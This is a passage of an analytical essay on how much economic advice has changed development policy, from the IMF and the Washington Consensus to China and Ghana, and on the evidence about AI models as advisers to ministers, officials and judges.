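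Whether cutting a deficit reduces debt as a share of national income depends on the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which national income falls when the government spends one unit less. Suppose debt and national income are both 100, the government cuts spending by 1, and it loses 0.3 in taxes for every unit of income lost. If the multiplier is 0.5, income falls to 99.5 and debt to 99.15, so debt falls to 99.6% of income. If the multiplier is 1.5, income falls to 98.5 and debt only to 99.45, so debt rises to 101% of income. An adviser who assumes a multiplier of 0.5 when it is actually 1.5 would recommend a cut that at first raises the debt ratio.

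Better analysis would have helped here. The evaluators found that the IMF has still not fully fixed the problem. Its staff have a tool that flags forecasts that assume an unrealistic multiplier, but in 2022 and 2023 they often gave no explanation for the flagged forecasts. For six rich countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States, the forecasts appeared to assume that budget changes would have no effect on growth, or the opposite of the usual effect.

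This mistake probably does less harm in poor countries, because their multipliers tend to be small. One possible reason is that people there spend much of any extra income on imports. De Lannoy and Lane cite estimates of 0.4 for Nigeria and 0.1 to 0.2 for Timor-Leste. They also found that reports on poor countries rarely gave such estimates.

The IMF made a more serious mistake with eight West African countries that share a currency. Year after year it projected that their debt would fall relative to their income, but the ratio rose from 2013 to 2022. This was partly because of debt that the deficit figures did not capture, which can come from state companies or from a fall in the currency's value that makes foreign debts larger. These additions averaged 1.5% of the region's income a year from 2013 to 2021, or about 13 percentage points in total before allowing for growth. The IMF stressed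 the problem in its reports on the region only in 2022 and 2023. A better forecaster, human or AI, could have noticed much earlier that the projections kept missing in the same direction, but finding the hidden debts would have required better accounts from the governments.

Good analysis can also fail to change an adviser's mind. In 2009 Germany adopted a strict deficit limit that allowed little extra borrowing in recessions and none for investment in infrastructure. Outside experts criticised the design early on, but the IMF supported it and was slow to recognise its flaws.

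A mistake by the IMF can spread more widely than one by a country's own economists, because the IMF advises nearly every government. Between 2010 and 2019, it recommended near-term budget tightening in 70 to 80% of its yearly reports on poor and middle-income countries. Many of those countries did have too much debt, but if IMF staff had misjudged what the countries could afford, they would have misled dozens of governments at once. Rich countries have their own economists who can argue back, which the IMF gives as one reason its advice has less influence on them.

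### Expert advice at almost no cost

Governments pay little for this help because the IMF and its donors cover most of the cost. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2022) rejected the evaluators' suggestion to ask richer recipients to contribute more, citing administrative difficulties and members' "limited appetite" for charges. Members may value the help and still prefer not to pay for it. But they already get expert advice nearly free and leave much of it unused, so price cannot be the only obstacle, and an AI adviser that made advice cheaper would not by itself change much.

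Defenders of better advice can reply that the IMF's help is free but scarce. Donors' interests partly determine which countries and subjects get it, and the teams that cover many low-income countries are small and change often. In the 2025 evaluation's survey, 9 of the 13 officials from low-income countries said the IMF's follow-up support was instrumental in carrying out major budget decisions. An adviser available every day could provide more of such support.

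The advice also has gaps that more expert time might fill. In the same survey, 92% of officials agreed that IMF staff had explained the reasons for their advice, but only 47% agreed that it took political constraints into account and 43% that it allowed for limits on what the administration could do. Just 32% agreed that it weighed the ideal policy against second-best alternatives. Few officials disagreed with any of these statements, and most of the others who did not agree were neutral or could not say.

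De Lannoy and Lane found similar gaps in the reports on low-income countries, some of which discussed one preferred policy and no alternatives. Members of the IMF's board told them that governments needed to hear more about why and how to reform, and less about what to do. In December 2025 the board generally agreed that staff should consider politics and capacity and, where appropriate, offer governments a range of options, according to the IMF's *Summing Up of the Executive Board Discussion*. The evaluation office has since planned a separate study of how the IMF deals with politics.

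Advice sometimes fails because of who gives it. In Haiti in 2022, costly fuel subsidies were the main threat to a government that collected very little tax, but IMF staff deliberately proposed no remedy. Earlier attempts to raise fuel taxes had failed, and Haitians associated them with an IMF programme, so staff thought more pressure would backfire. Staff later reported that the government had ended the subsidies.

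## Countries that changed course and the part advisers played

Haiti's government ended its fuel subsidies after IMF staff deliberately kept quiet about them. But studying decisions one at a time may miss most of what advisers achieve, because economists also teach future ministers and gradually change what educated people everywhere consider sensible policy. That influence would appear across many countries over decades, and counting the recommendations a government followed would not reveal it.

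### The retreat of extreme policies

In the 1980s and 1990s the World Bank, the IMF and many economists urged poor countries to control inflation, open up to trade and rely more on markets, a package that came to be called the Washington Consensus. Growth in Africa and Latin America stayed weak, and by the early 2000s most economists considered the package a failure. William Easterly, who had been one of the doubters, returned to the question in *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019), using data up to 2015.

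He tracked five signs of very bad policy: inflation above 40%, savings accounts that lose more than 20% of their purchasing power a year, a badly overvalued currency, abnormally little trade, and a black-market premium on foreign currency above 40%. The premium is the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate. If the official rate is 10 pesos to the dollar and the street rate is 15, an exporter who has to sell $100 to the central bank gets 1,000 pesos instead of 1,500, which is a tax of one third on exporting. Anyone allowed to buy dollars at the official rate can resell them for a 50% profit, so a government can grant that permission as a valuable favour.

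Until the early 1990s, more than 35% of countries had at least one of these extreme conditions. By 2015 almost none did. In Africa, about half of countries had a high black-market premium in the 1980s, but in the most recent years no country there recorded one above 20%. Growth improved in the countries that had extreme conditions to correct.

| Countries | Growth per person, 1980–1998 | Growth per person, 1999–2015 |
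|---|---|---|
| 92 with an extreme condition at some point in 1980–1998 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 52 without one | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Growing at 2.1% a year instead of 0.7% for seventeen years leaves people about 26% richer. Easterly also estimated how much slower growth is in years with extreme policies, and applied this estimate to the policy improvement in each region. The improvement would account for 1.3 of the 1.8 percentage points by which growth rose in Africa, and for all of the 1.7-point rise in Latin America.

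Governments with very different politics gave up the same harmful policies within about fifteen years, and some of them lost a good way of rewarding friends by doing so. This is probably the best evidence that ideas matter for whole countries. If leaders' interests alone explained bad policy, it would be odd for so many leaders' interests to change at once. Easterly finds it hard to see what besides the economic reform movement could have produced such a common trend.

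The collapse of the Soviet Union, debt crises that left governments without the money to defend unrealistic exchange rates, and the conditions lenders attached to their loans may also have led countries to change course. Easterly makes no claim about causes. Governments in a slump often print money because tax revenue has dried up, so poor growth can cause high inflation as well as result from it. Allowing for civil wars and export prices changed his results little, but he picked the 92 countries because something had gone badly wrong in them, and some would have recovered anyway. He also doesn't measure advice, and he leaves open whether the Washington Consensus had a delayed effect or policymakers became better educated.

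When Easterly used only the data available up to 1998, better policy predicted no growth gain in either region. A careful economist summarising the research in 2005 would have told a minister that these reforms had disappointed, but much of the later evidence points the other way.

His results are also much weaker for moderately bad policies, such as inflation between 20% and 40%. Advice may therefore help most by steering governments away from disastrous policies, but most governments had already stopped making these mistakes by 2015. Argentina and Turkey have had inflation above 40% since then, although both countries have many economists.

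Even if better policy caused all of the 92 countries' improvement relative to the others, it added only 1.9 points a year. In Amodei's dream scenario, better decisions add about ten points.

### Income after sustained reform

Other researchers try to get closer to causes by dating each country's reform and comparing the country with similar ones that did not reform. Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, found 49 sudden, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom across 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. Ten years later, the reformers were 16% richer than they would otherwise have been, according to the highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020). That is about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

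Alessio Terzi and Pasquale Marrazzo found a smaller gain from 23 reforms between 1961 and 2000, about 6 percentage points of income per person over a decade (abstract reproduced in Free Market Alternative, 2026). They used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without a reform by following a blend of other countries' incomes, such as two-thirds of one neighbour's and one-third of another's, that had moved like the reforming country's income for years beforehand.

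Such comparisons are weak because reforms seldom happen alone. A new government may end a war, win debt relief and cut tariffs in the same year, and the comparison would attribute their combined effect to the tariff cuts. Grier and Grier's definition adds another problem because it counts only reforms that lasted. Suppose ten governments reform, and the five with good harvests continue while the five with bad harvests reverse course. The study would count only the five that continued, so the reforms would appear to work even if they had no effect.

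Higher average income can also hide losses. *The Washington Counterfactual* (Developing Economics, 2021) objects that the method compares real countries with fictitious ones. It adds that poverty tended to rise in indebted countries that adopted the reforms, while health and schooling got worse. Archibong, Coulibaly and Okonjo-Iweala (2021) partly reconcile the two sides in *Washington Consensus Reforms and Lessons for Economic Performance in Sub-Saharan Africa*. They find that African reformers did worse at first but grew faster after 2000, and that the reforms worked best where governments combined them with policies for the poor.

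The Cato Institute's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* summarises a study of 30 large reforms by Jonathan Hartley and co-authors. They found little gain, or a small loss, in the first few years, and growth picked up only after three to five years. This delay is itself a political problem, because a president with a four-year term could do exactly what the economists recommend and leave office before growth improved.

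### China invites the economists

China is the most impressive single case. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and his successors had seen how far the country had fallen behind. China joined the World Bank in May 1980. The Bank's economists spent two months there late that year and published a three-volume study in 1983.

The Bank could not force policies on China. China's foreign debt was only 4% of its national income in 1980, compared with 44% in Hungary and 66% in Poland, as Pachetti shows in *A merger of equals*. The Bank's lending in 1982 was about 0.1% of China's income. Its staff admitted in an internal paper that they knew little about how the country worked, and they limited themselves to "suggestions and options". They accepted state ownership and gradual reform while the Bank was starting to demand faster market reforms elsewhere.

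In 1984 China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, said publicly that his government would not mind if parts of the World Bank's next report misread China. Pachetti thinks Zhao was using the Bank to strengthen his side in an argument with more conservative leaders.

The best-known exchange began on 2 September 1985, when Chinese officials and foreign economists set off down the Yangtze on the cruise ship *Bashan* for a week of talks, which Julian Gewirtz describes in his history *Unlikely Partners*. A research body under the state's reform commission sponsored the meeting, and the World Bank invited the foreigners, according to Caixin Global's *How the Compass Used to Steer China’s Reforms First Took Form* (2018). The foreigners included the American Nobel laureate James Tobin and the Hungarian János Kornai, who had written a famous book on why socialist economies always run short of goods.

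Tobin gave a lesson in monetary policy and told his hosts to get inflation below 7%. Kornai drew several possible economic systems on a blackboard and recommended one in which firms compete in markets while the state manages the economy as a whole. Batson (2017) explains in *The lasting influence of “Kornai fever” in China* that the Chinese reformers no longer wanted central planning but were worried about a pure market, and that Kornai's formula helped them reconcile the two. Zhao used Kornai's analysis in party meetings that same month. In 1987 a party congress adopted a similar formula, and in 1993 the "socialist market economy" entered the constitution.

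Foreign advisers helped Chinese reformers by giving them a clearer idea of where to take the economy. Kornai found it strange that Hungary, his own small country, had mostly ignored him while a country as large as China listened. His ideas were the same in both countries, so the difference must lie in the listeners.

But China's farm reforms, which started the boom, came years before the cruise, and the Chinese had worked out the two-price system themselves. Tobin's most specific advice had little lasting effect, since anger about inflation helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square in 1989. The party then removed Zhao and held his contacts with foreign economists against him.

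It is hard to judge how much the foreign advisers mattered because both sides have an interest in the story. The party describes the reforms as its own work, while the Bank and its former staff have reason to remember their part favorably. Pachetti gives China the "lion's share" of the credit and points out that researchers will need Chinese archives that are still largely closed.

### Arthur Lewis in Ghana

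In 1952 Kwame Nkrumah, then leading the Gold Coast towards independence as Ghana, asked W. Arthur Lewis to report on how to build up industry. Lewis, an economist from St Lucia who later won the Nobel Prize, was about as good an adviser as a new country could have hoped for. He had campaigned against colonialism, and he distrusted both unregulated markets and grand plans.

Lewis advised the government to put farming first and public services second, with only modest help for factories, as Kanbur (2016) recounts in *W. Arthur Lewis and the Roots of Ghanaian Economic Policy*. Ghana had plenty of land and too few workers, so he reasoned that new factories would have to raise wages to draw people off farms, unlike in India or Egypt, where the countryside had more workers than it needed. Farmers whose output was not growing also could not buy much from the factories. He concluded that farms had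 to become more productive before industry could expand. The legislature accepted his report in 1954.

When Lewis returned in October 1957 as chief economic adviser to independent Ghana, high cocoa prices had given the government a large surplus, much of which it had already promised to projects that maintained its political support. In August 1958 Lewis complained to Nkrumah that £18 million of a £100 million development plan was going to the prime minister's "own pet schemes", at the expense of water supplies, health centres, technical schools and roads. They also quarrelled over a programme to spray cocoa trees. Lewis wanted the agriculture ministry to run it, while Nkrumah preferred the marketing board, whose contracts he could more easily use for political ends.

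Nkrumah replied in December that the advice was sound but that "I am a politician and must gamble on the future". Lewis left that month, after fifteen months in the job. In terms of the four steps from advice to results, the better option had reached Nkrumah and he believed it, but he chose something else, so a cleverer economist would have run into the same problem.

Kanbur defends Nkrumah, arguing that Ghana's regions and ethnic groups had little in common except a colonial border, and that a leader may have to spend inefficiently to keep such a country together. He adds that the Volta dam, which Lewis opposed, looks more valuable in hindsight than in the cost-benefit calculations of the time. According to Decker's *Advice Never Hurts the Giver*, the American government and the World Bank helped to pay for the dam partly as a Cold War move, and Nkrumah's advisers sometimes influenced him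 and sometimes only reflected his changing loyalties.

Lewis also made a serious political mistake when he agreed that the state should keep the cocoa surplus for development instead of passing it on to farmers. Times Higher Education's *Poor man's hero, politicians' bane* faults him for not foreseeing the farmers' anger and for trusting Nkrumah to spend the money well. His economic argument was respectable, but the policy gave the government the money for the schemes he objected to. Acemoglu and Robinson warn against this kind of advice.

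### Did planners make East Asia rich?

South Korea, Taiwan and later China did far better than the reformers in these studies, growing at close to 10% a year for long periods. Amodei's forecast relies on the idea that their planners achieved this through a few key policies.

The governments of South Korea and Taiwan had real influence over industry. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden describes how South Korea's government gave favoured firms cheap credit and protection from imports, and in return required them to meet targets, above all for exports. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) describes similar policies in Taiwan, where officials steered investment towards industries they wanted to build up. South Korea also shows that choices matter, because it had the same people and location in the 1950s, when its results were disappointing.

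However, many governments subsidised industry, including Nkrumah's in Ghana and many in Latin America, but South Korea's could withdraw the subsidies from firms that failed. Suppose a ministry lends cheaply to ten companies and three of them never export anything. The ministry can easily see which three to cut off, but doing so may be hard if their owners are the president's relatives. Exports also gave the government a way to judge which firms were efficient, because a firm can mislead a ministry more easily than it can mislead customers abroad.

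Peter Evans argues in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that some states could change course because they recruited officials on merit and gave them long careers, and because those officials had close ties to business but stayed independent of it. In *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (2005), Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater explain why politicians allowed this. They argue that rulers in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore faced military threats and possible unrest at home, and had no oil or minerals to pay for defence or to calm the unrest. These rulers needed growth to survive, whereas Nkrumah had revenue from Ghana's cocoa.

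On this account, good decisions were necessary, but the shortage was of officials who could enforce them and rulers who needed them enforced. A supporter of AI advice can reply that those officials supplied intelligence, which AI could now provide to governments that lack such officials. AI might help a government judge which firms deserve support, but it would not help officials refuse support to the president's relatives.

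It is also unclear which lesson an adviser should draw, because East Asia's governments directed credit and protected industries, while the reforms that Grier and Grier study moved countries in the opposite direction. The Atlantic Council's *Pathways to economic prosperity* treats the successes of state-led development as a puzzle for the view that economic freedom brings prosperity.

The planners may also get credit for luck. Pritchett and Summers (2014) found in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* that very fast growth seldom lasts and tends to return to the world average. If the world average is 2% and three-tenths of a country's lead over it carries into the next decade, a country growing at 9% should expect about 4% in that decade. In hindsight, the planners in the few countries that kept growing at 9% will seem brilliant, though others did much the same and had worse luck.

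Luck probably doesn't explain three or four decades of such growth in several neighbouring countries. Pritchett and Summers call China's record remarkable, but they also find that rapid growth in developing countries often ends in a sudden drop. Even excellent advice would therefore have to keep working for much longer than one reform takes. The dream scenario requires most poor countries to achieve at the same time what only a handful have managed.

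### Leaders who trained as economists

If bad policy comes from a lack of knowledge, leaders who have that knowledge should govern differently. Axel Dreher, Michael Lamla, Sarah Lein and a co-author tested this in *The impact of political leaders' profession and education on reforms* (2009), using data on more than 500 heads of government in 73 countries between 1970 and 2002. They found more market reform under former entrepreneurs, professional scientists and trained economists.

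This fits the idea that knowledge matters, but parties and voters may choose an economist because their country has already decided to reform or is in a financial crisis. The reforms would then follow from the decision or the crisis. Entrepreneurs and scientists also did well in the same study, which suggests that something other than knowledge of economics mattered. Wade found that engineers had more to do with industrial planning in Taiwan than economists did.

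Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol avoid part of this problem in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011). They looked at leaders who left office because they died naturally or fell terminally ill, so the timing did not depend on voters or a crisis. They found that a leader's education affects growth. But they measured education in general, which may reflect intelligence, contacts or family background as much as anything learned in a lecture. The finding also may not apply to advisers, who lack a leader's power.

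### What had changed when governments listened

Zhao and Nkrumah both asked for their advisers, so an invitation is not enough to ensure that advice is followed. Zhao wanted help with something his side of the party had already decided to do, after the old system had visibly failed and while money was short. Nkrumah wanted an eminent economist to support a programme he had already promised to his allies, and with the cocoa surplus he had enough money to ignore the economist. The World Bank's strategy for Peru's highlands also had no influence until a new government took office.

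Advice seems to work when something else, such as a ruler's death, an election or an empty treasury, has already made leaders look for a new policy. Advisers are still valuable then, because the government needs answers quickly and will use the ones that exist. Kornai's *Economics of Shortage*, for example, was already five years old when Chinese officials and foreign economists met aboard the *Bashan* in 1985. An adviser who is always available and has worked out the options in advance would be well placed for such moments, but could not make them more frequent.

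This pattern comes from a few famous cases, and cases usually become famous because something dramatic followed. Historians write less about new governments that asked for help and received bad advice, or about governments that reformed without foreign economists. For a fairer test, researchers could use the sudden deaths of leaders that Besley and colleagues studied, and compare how much policy changed under successors who brought in outside advisers and under those who did not.

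## AI as an adviser to ministers and officials

Kornai's ideas happened to be in print when China's leaders were looking for ideas. A government that uses an AI model depends less on such luck, because it can ask for options whenever it needs them. Amodei expects advice like this to speed up growth greatly. Whether it does depends on how good the advice is and which of the four steps from advice to results it improves.

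### What changes when the adviser is a model

AI makes the biggest difference at the first step, getting a better option to the person who decides. A visiting expert may take months to arrange, stays for a few weeks and covers one subject. A model answers at once, costs little per question, and is still available if the minister's staff discover two months later that the plan they agreed breaks the budget law. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, a World Bank tool that answers questions from more than 4,000 of the Bank's reports and links each claim to a page. One user said that a search that sometimes took four days now took a few minutes.

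AVA supports more than 60 languages, so a tool like it could avoid the slow translations that spoiled some of the Bank's reports in French-speaking West Africa. But 84% of the queries were in English. Users said they work in English whatever they speak at home, though people who work in other languages may also have been less likely to sign up.

At the second step, belief, a model has some advantages over a lender's expert. It has no stake in winning another contract, and a tax official can tell it about problems in the filing room without worrying that they will become loan conditions. Officials can also check its claims when it cites sources. Of the 20 AVA users interviewed, 17 gave the citations the top mark for usefulness.

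Privacy is one reason to distrust AI advisers. In The News' *The future is not paperwork*, a Pakistani minister of state complains that officials who put questions to foreign models give away the country's data and then pay to use what others make from it, which the minister calls "digital sharecropping". A finance minister who asks a model about devaluing the currency has a more urgent worry, because anyone who learned of the question could sell the currency first. A ministry can keep its questions private by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it may then get worse advice.

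AI changes the last two steps less. Before proposing anything, a model can read a country's constitution, its last ten budgets and the coalition agreement, which few visiting experts have time to do. It can't read what nobody has written down, such as which governor would block a reform. Once the minister has decided, a model can draft the regulations and answer questions from district offices, but the reform still depends on the staff there following the regulations.

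### Forecasting what a programme will do

Ministers often choose between programmes that nobody has tried in their country. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether AI models can predict the effects of such programmes. She gave models without web access the plans that researchers register before a trial and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. She then compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

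The newest model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts came within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result. World Vision's contract teachers in Kenya raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, so a forecast off by that much would have been about 0.13 or 0.23.

The table compares Astra with an older model and two simple rules. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so a few bad misses weigh heavily. The last column covers the 538 results with enough detail to subtract the error due to chance in the trials themselves, which no forecaster could have predicted.

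| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Error after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Always guess the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always guess no effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

For each result, the models also gave a range meant to contain it 80% of the time. For all but the oldest of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and forecasts were less accurate where the ranges were wider. A ministry can use reliable ranges to judge when a pilot is worth paying for.

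These results are impressive, and Vivalt reasonably concludes that forecasts could inform policy where no trial exists. But they don't yet show that a model can advise a finance minister. Vivalt compares the models with simple rules, not with human experts. A few papers account for much of the error, so a ministry would occasionally get a very bad forecast. None of the 36 papers is about exchange rates or interest rates. Most test interventions on individuals, such as tutoring or messages to job seekers. At least seven come from low- and middle-income countries, including Sierra Leone, Kenya and India.

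The models also had detailed research plans, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A minister with a two-page proposal can't give them as much detail. And the models forecast what a trial will find while researchers are watching. In Kenya, the same contract teachers achieved much less under the ministry than under the charity, so an accurate forecast of the charity's result would have misled the government.

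Models may also be better at imitating people than at predicting how they respond to something new. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examines two trials, one in villages in Ghana and one in Sweden, that raised COVID-19 vaccination with interventions ranging from information to cash. Models trained on a pilot of a trial could reproduce the vaccination rate in each of its groups. The study cautions that this is not the same as predicting the response to an intervention. Having to run a pilot first also reduces what a ministry saves by using a model.

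### Models and economists on contested questions

Other tests, such as *EconCausal* (2025), draw on published research. *EconCausal* gives a model the setting of a study from a leading economics or finance journal, along with a cause and an outcome, and the model must say whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. In a small comparison, three economists each answered ten questions per task. On their worst task they got 7 of 30 answers right (23%). On the same questions, models that companies sell as a service averaged 50%, and open models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 39%. The gap varied across tasks, and three economists are too few to represent the profession. The models may also have trained on some of the papers, but knowing the literature is a large part of what a minister wants from an adviser.

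The models' mistakes are systematic. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,056 cases, out of 10,490 in the benchmark, where supporters of government intervention and supporters of markets would expect different results. For example, supporters of markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect little harm. In 878 of the 1,056 cases, the published finding matched what one side expected.

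Seventeen of 20 models were more accurate when supporters of intervention were right than when supporters of markets were right. Commercial models got 72.5% of the first kind of case right and 64.1% of the second. The gap was 14 points among open models. It remained about as large when Lee and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty. The gap was about 20 points in health care and 1 point in trade, so a minister asking about tariffs would have less to worry about than one asking about hospital subsidies.

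Older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, had the largest gaps. Two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, leaned slightly the other way. The tilt may therefore fade as models improve, but a poor government that wants to keep its questions private would probably run a small open model. Open models were also about 11 points less accurate than commercial ones on questions where the two sides agree.

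A minister can normally guard against a biased adviser by consulting several with different interests, but that helps less if most of them share the same bias. The IMF's mistakes spread because it advises nearly every government, and an AI model that many finance ministries use could mislead them all in the same way at once.

### Trials with officials

The earliest large trial taught officials about AI but did not give them an AI adviser. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, the economists who had taught econometrics to Pakistani civil servants, planned to assign 300 senior deputy ministers by lottery to three groups of 100 (*Training Policymakers in AI*, 2021). One group would attend a two-day workshop in November 2021 on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would attend one on its dangers, and the third would get no training.

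Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) report in *AI Education as State Capacity* that AI training changed officials' attitudes to adopting AI and the funds they allocated to digital projects. Teaching officials to campaign for fairness in AI made them less willing to adopt it and reduced this funding. The AI training raised citizens' ratings of officials on an online platform, especially for handling land disputes, while the fairness training lowered them.

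Funding and citizens' ratings are better measures than a survey of attitudes, although the researchers had registered only attitudes and policy decisions as their main outcomes. A trial with groups of 100 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The results also show that senior officials are easy to sway in either direction. Officials who spend more on digital projects after hearing about the benefits, or less after hearing about the dangers, have not necessarily made better decisions. The workshop took place a year before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of how officials use today's models.

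The evaluation of AVA comes closer to testing advice. The 2,764 people who signed up were mostly development researchers and practitioners. A lottery gave 2,212 of them immediate access and made the other 552 wait. At the end, the offer of access had no significant effect on how much time people said AI saved them. The group with access reported saving about 0.6 fewer hours a week than the waiting group, with a plausible range from 1.4 hours fewer to 0.25 hours more. Nearly three-quarters of users had opened the tool for only one session.

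The main reason may be that the people waiting were using other AI services. About 80% of them had used one in the previous week, compared with 24% of those who used AVA. The trial therefore mostly compared a specialised tool with ChatGPT and its competitors, and it can't show what AI adds for someone who has none. Only 11% of the group with access and 22% of the group without it answered the final survey, and those who answered may not have been typical of their groups.

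Karnatak and colleagues also found that people who came back to AVA saved between 1.8 and 3.3 more hours a week than those who used it once. But users chose whether to come back, and both groups reported that AI saved them less time at the end than at the start. On the lower measure, the saving fell by about 2.8 hours among people who used AVA once and by about 0.9 hours among those who returned. Of those who answered the final survey, 89% would recommend AVA, but satisfaction is a poor guide to usefulness here. The International Growth Centre's article *From promise to practice* cites a trial in which AI made experienced software developers 19% slower while they believed it had made them faster.

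The best evidence that AI helps officials in a poor country comes from Pakistan's courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law and past rulings, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

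The judges with specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. District courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At median exposure, a court resolved 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year, and slightly fewer of its decisions went to appeal. The researchers estimate savings of at least $10 for each dollar spent. They recorded resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the estimate compares districts that happened to get more or fewer trained judges, which is less precise than comparing individual judges.

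The training steered judges towards summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. That suggests AI helps most with tasks where the official can easily spot a mistake. A minister who asks whether to devalue the currency would find the answer hard to check. Judges can also use the assistance immediately in their own rulings, while a minister's decision still needs the cabinet to approve it and government offices to carry it out.

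A trial in Sri Lanka will test advice on economic policy more directly. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva 2026) describes a platform that searches Sri Lankan policy documents and donors' evaluations, summarises them and shows its sources. From September 2026 to September 2027, 30 officials who write or review policy papers will have access to the platform and 30 others will not.

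With so few people, the trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 standard deviations, large enough to lift the average official above three-quarters of the comparison group. In Brazil, attending the evidence session raised mayors' use of reminder letters by about 0.2 standard deviations. This trial would probably miss an effect of that size, so the platform may have worked even if the trial detects nothing. The trial's main outcomes are a questionnaire on attitudes and one question on practice, but the researchers will also check whether the officials' policy papers cite more evidence, which would be more informative.

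### What governments use it for now

Most uses of AI that governments and their advisers describe are more modest than advising a minister. The World Bank has AVA and another assistant, ImpactAI, which turns studies of development programmes into summaries and comparisons for officials. IMF economists have used language models to judge how far governments agreed with the Fund's advice and acted on it. Zambia's finance ministry runs an Evidence Lab with support from the IGC, which has also tested AI with the country's statistics agency.

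That test is an example of a useful small task. Staff had to sort people's descriptions of their work into detailed codes, using 300-page manuals. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, did better than human coders at classifying industries and broad types of occupation. IGC estimates that using it could save about 130 working days a year, roughly half of one person's time. A human or AI adviser to the same ministry would need accurate labour statistics.

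Albania uses AI to align its laws with the European Union's, and Rwanda has built dashboards that track public services, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026). Albania's task is close to ideal for AI, because the government has already decided what it wants and the work is comparing two sets of texts. But as the reforms adopted only on paper showed, a government can copy the European Union's laws without gaining the administrative capacity to carry them out.

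Officials probably use AI more than official documents suggest. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of officials that Google and the British foreign ministry helped to organise, warns about "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools. It gives no figures, but a junior official who writes a minister's briefing with a chatbot may already influence policy more than any government platform does.

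According to the United Nations University, a training programme called GovAI will help Pakistan's civil servants gain practical skills in AI. In the country's courts, a general course did much less than one about a particular tool and task, which suggests that the content of such training matters a great deal.

### Data, politics and the case for speed

Umar Saif, a former technology minister of Pakistan who now runs an AI company, thinks neither advice nor technology is the main obstacle. In VoxDev's *AI policy in developing countries* (2026), he describes putting Punjab's paper land records into a database. The area of farmland appeared to grow by 20% each time the government bought wheat, because local elites had altered the records to collect subsidies meant for small farmers. Health officials thought their vaccination programme was adequate until health workers logged the location of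 each vaccination, and the map showed that the programme was reaching 18% of the province.

In both cases, a model that relied on the official figures would have given bad advice. Saif says the computer systems were easy to buy, and the hard part was persuading local politicians and officials who gained from controlling the information. If he is right, a ministry should open up its records before it pays for an AI adviser. His examples also show that a government can be badly wrong about basic facts, as Ethiopia's officials were, and that collecting better information can make a big difference.

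Improving data can have side effects. In *Spillovers in State Capacity Building*, Aman-Rana and Minaudier used the gradual spread of Punjab's digital land records to show that digitisation reduced agricultural tax collection. Taxable land and income had not shrunk, but local officials had become less able to collect the tax. The reform may still have been worthwhile, since it exposed the false wheat claims, but an adviser who counted only the better records would have missed the fall in tax collection.

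IGC holds that AI can make capable systems faster but will not fix broken ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the four steps, in which good advice helps governments more when they already work well. But AI also helped in Pakistan's courts, despite a severe backlog and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people in the country. Judges there win their posts through competitive exams and decide cases themselves, so they may be a capable part of a weak state. A ministry could look for such capable parts within its own administration instead of asking whether the whole government is ready.

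The Tony Blair Institute argues that poor countries should adopt AI quickly because they have fewer old computer systems to replace. It compares them with Germany and Japan, which grew rich in the nineteenth century by reorganising the state to use other countries' inventions. Officials at the Wilton Park meeting added that in overstretched public services, doing without AI can be as risky as using it. That is a fair point, since many officials in poor countries have no expert to ask, and a fallible model is better than nothing if someone checks its answers.

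However, the institute's own conditions remove much of the urgency. It says weak data, unreliable electricity and unsuitable institutions are the binding constraints for many governments, and it warns against publishing AI strategies without a budget. The institute also advises governments on this kind of reform, so it has an interest in their pursuing it. Copying AI policies can become another reform that exists only on paper. Participants at Wilton Park heard that, across 135 countries, only 55% of nearly 500 official frameworks for responsible AI were being put into practice.

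### Looking for a reform the minister can survive

Supporters of AI advice can fairly reply that earlier advisers may have failed because they offered one textbook reform that the minister lacked the political support to carry out. A model could work through hundreds of designs and find one that protects the people who would otherwise block it, as China's two-price system for grain did.

Suppose each policy design has a 5% chance of being acceptable to everyone with the power to block it, independently of the others. A visiting expert who offers two designs has about a 10% chance of including an acceptable one, while an AI model that generates fifty has about a 92% chance. That would be a large improvement for a government whose main problem is a shortage of ideas.

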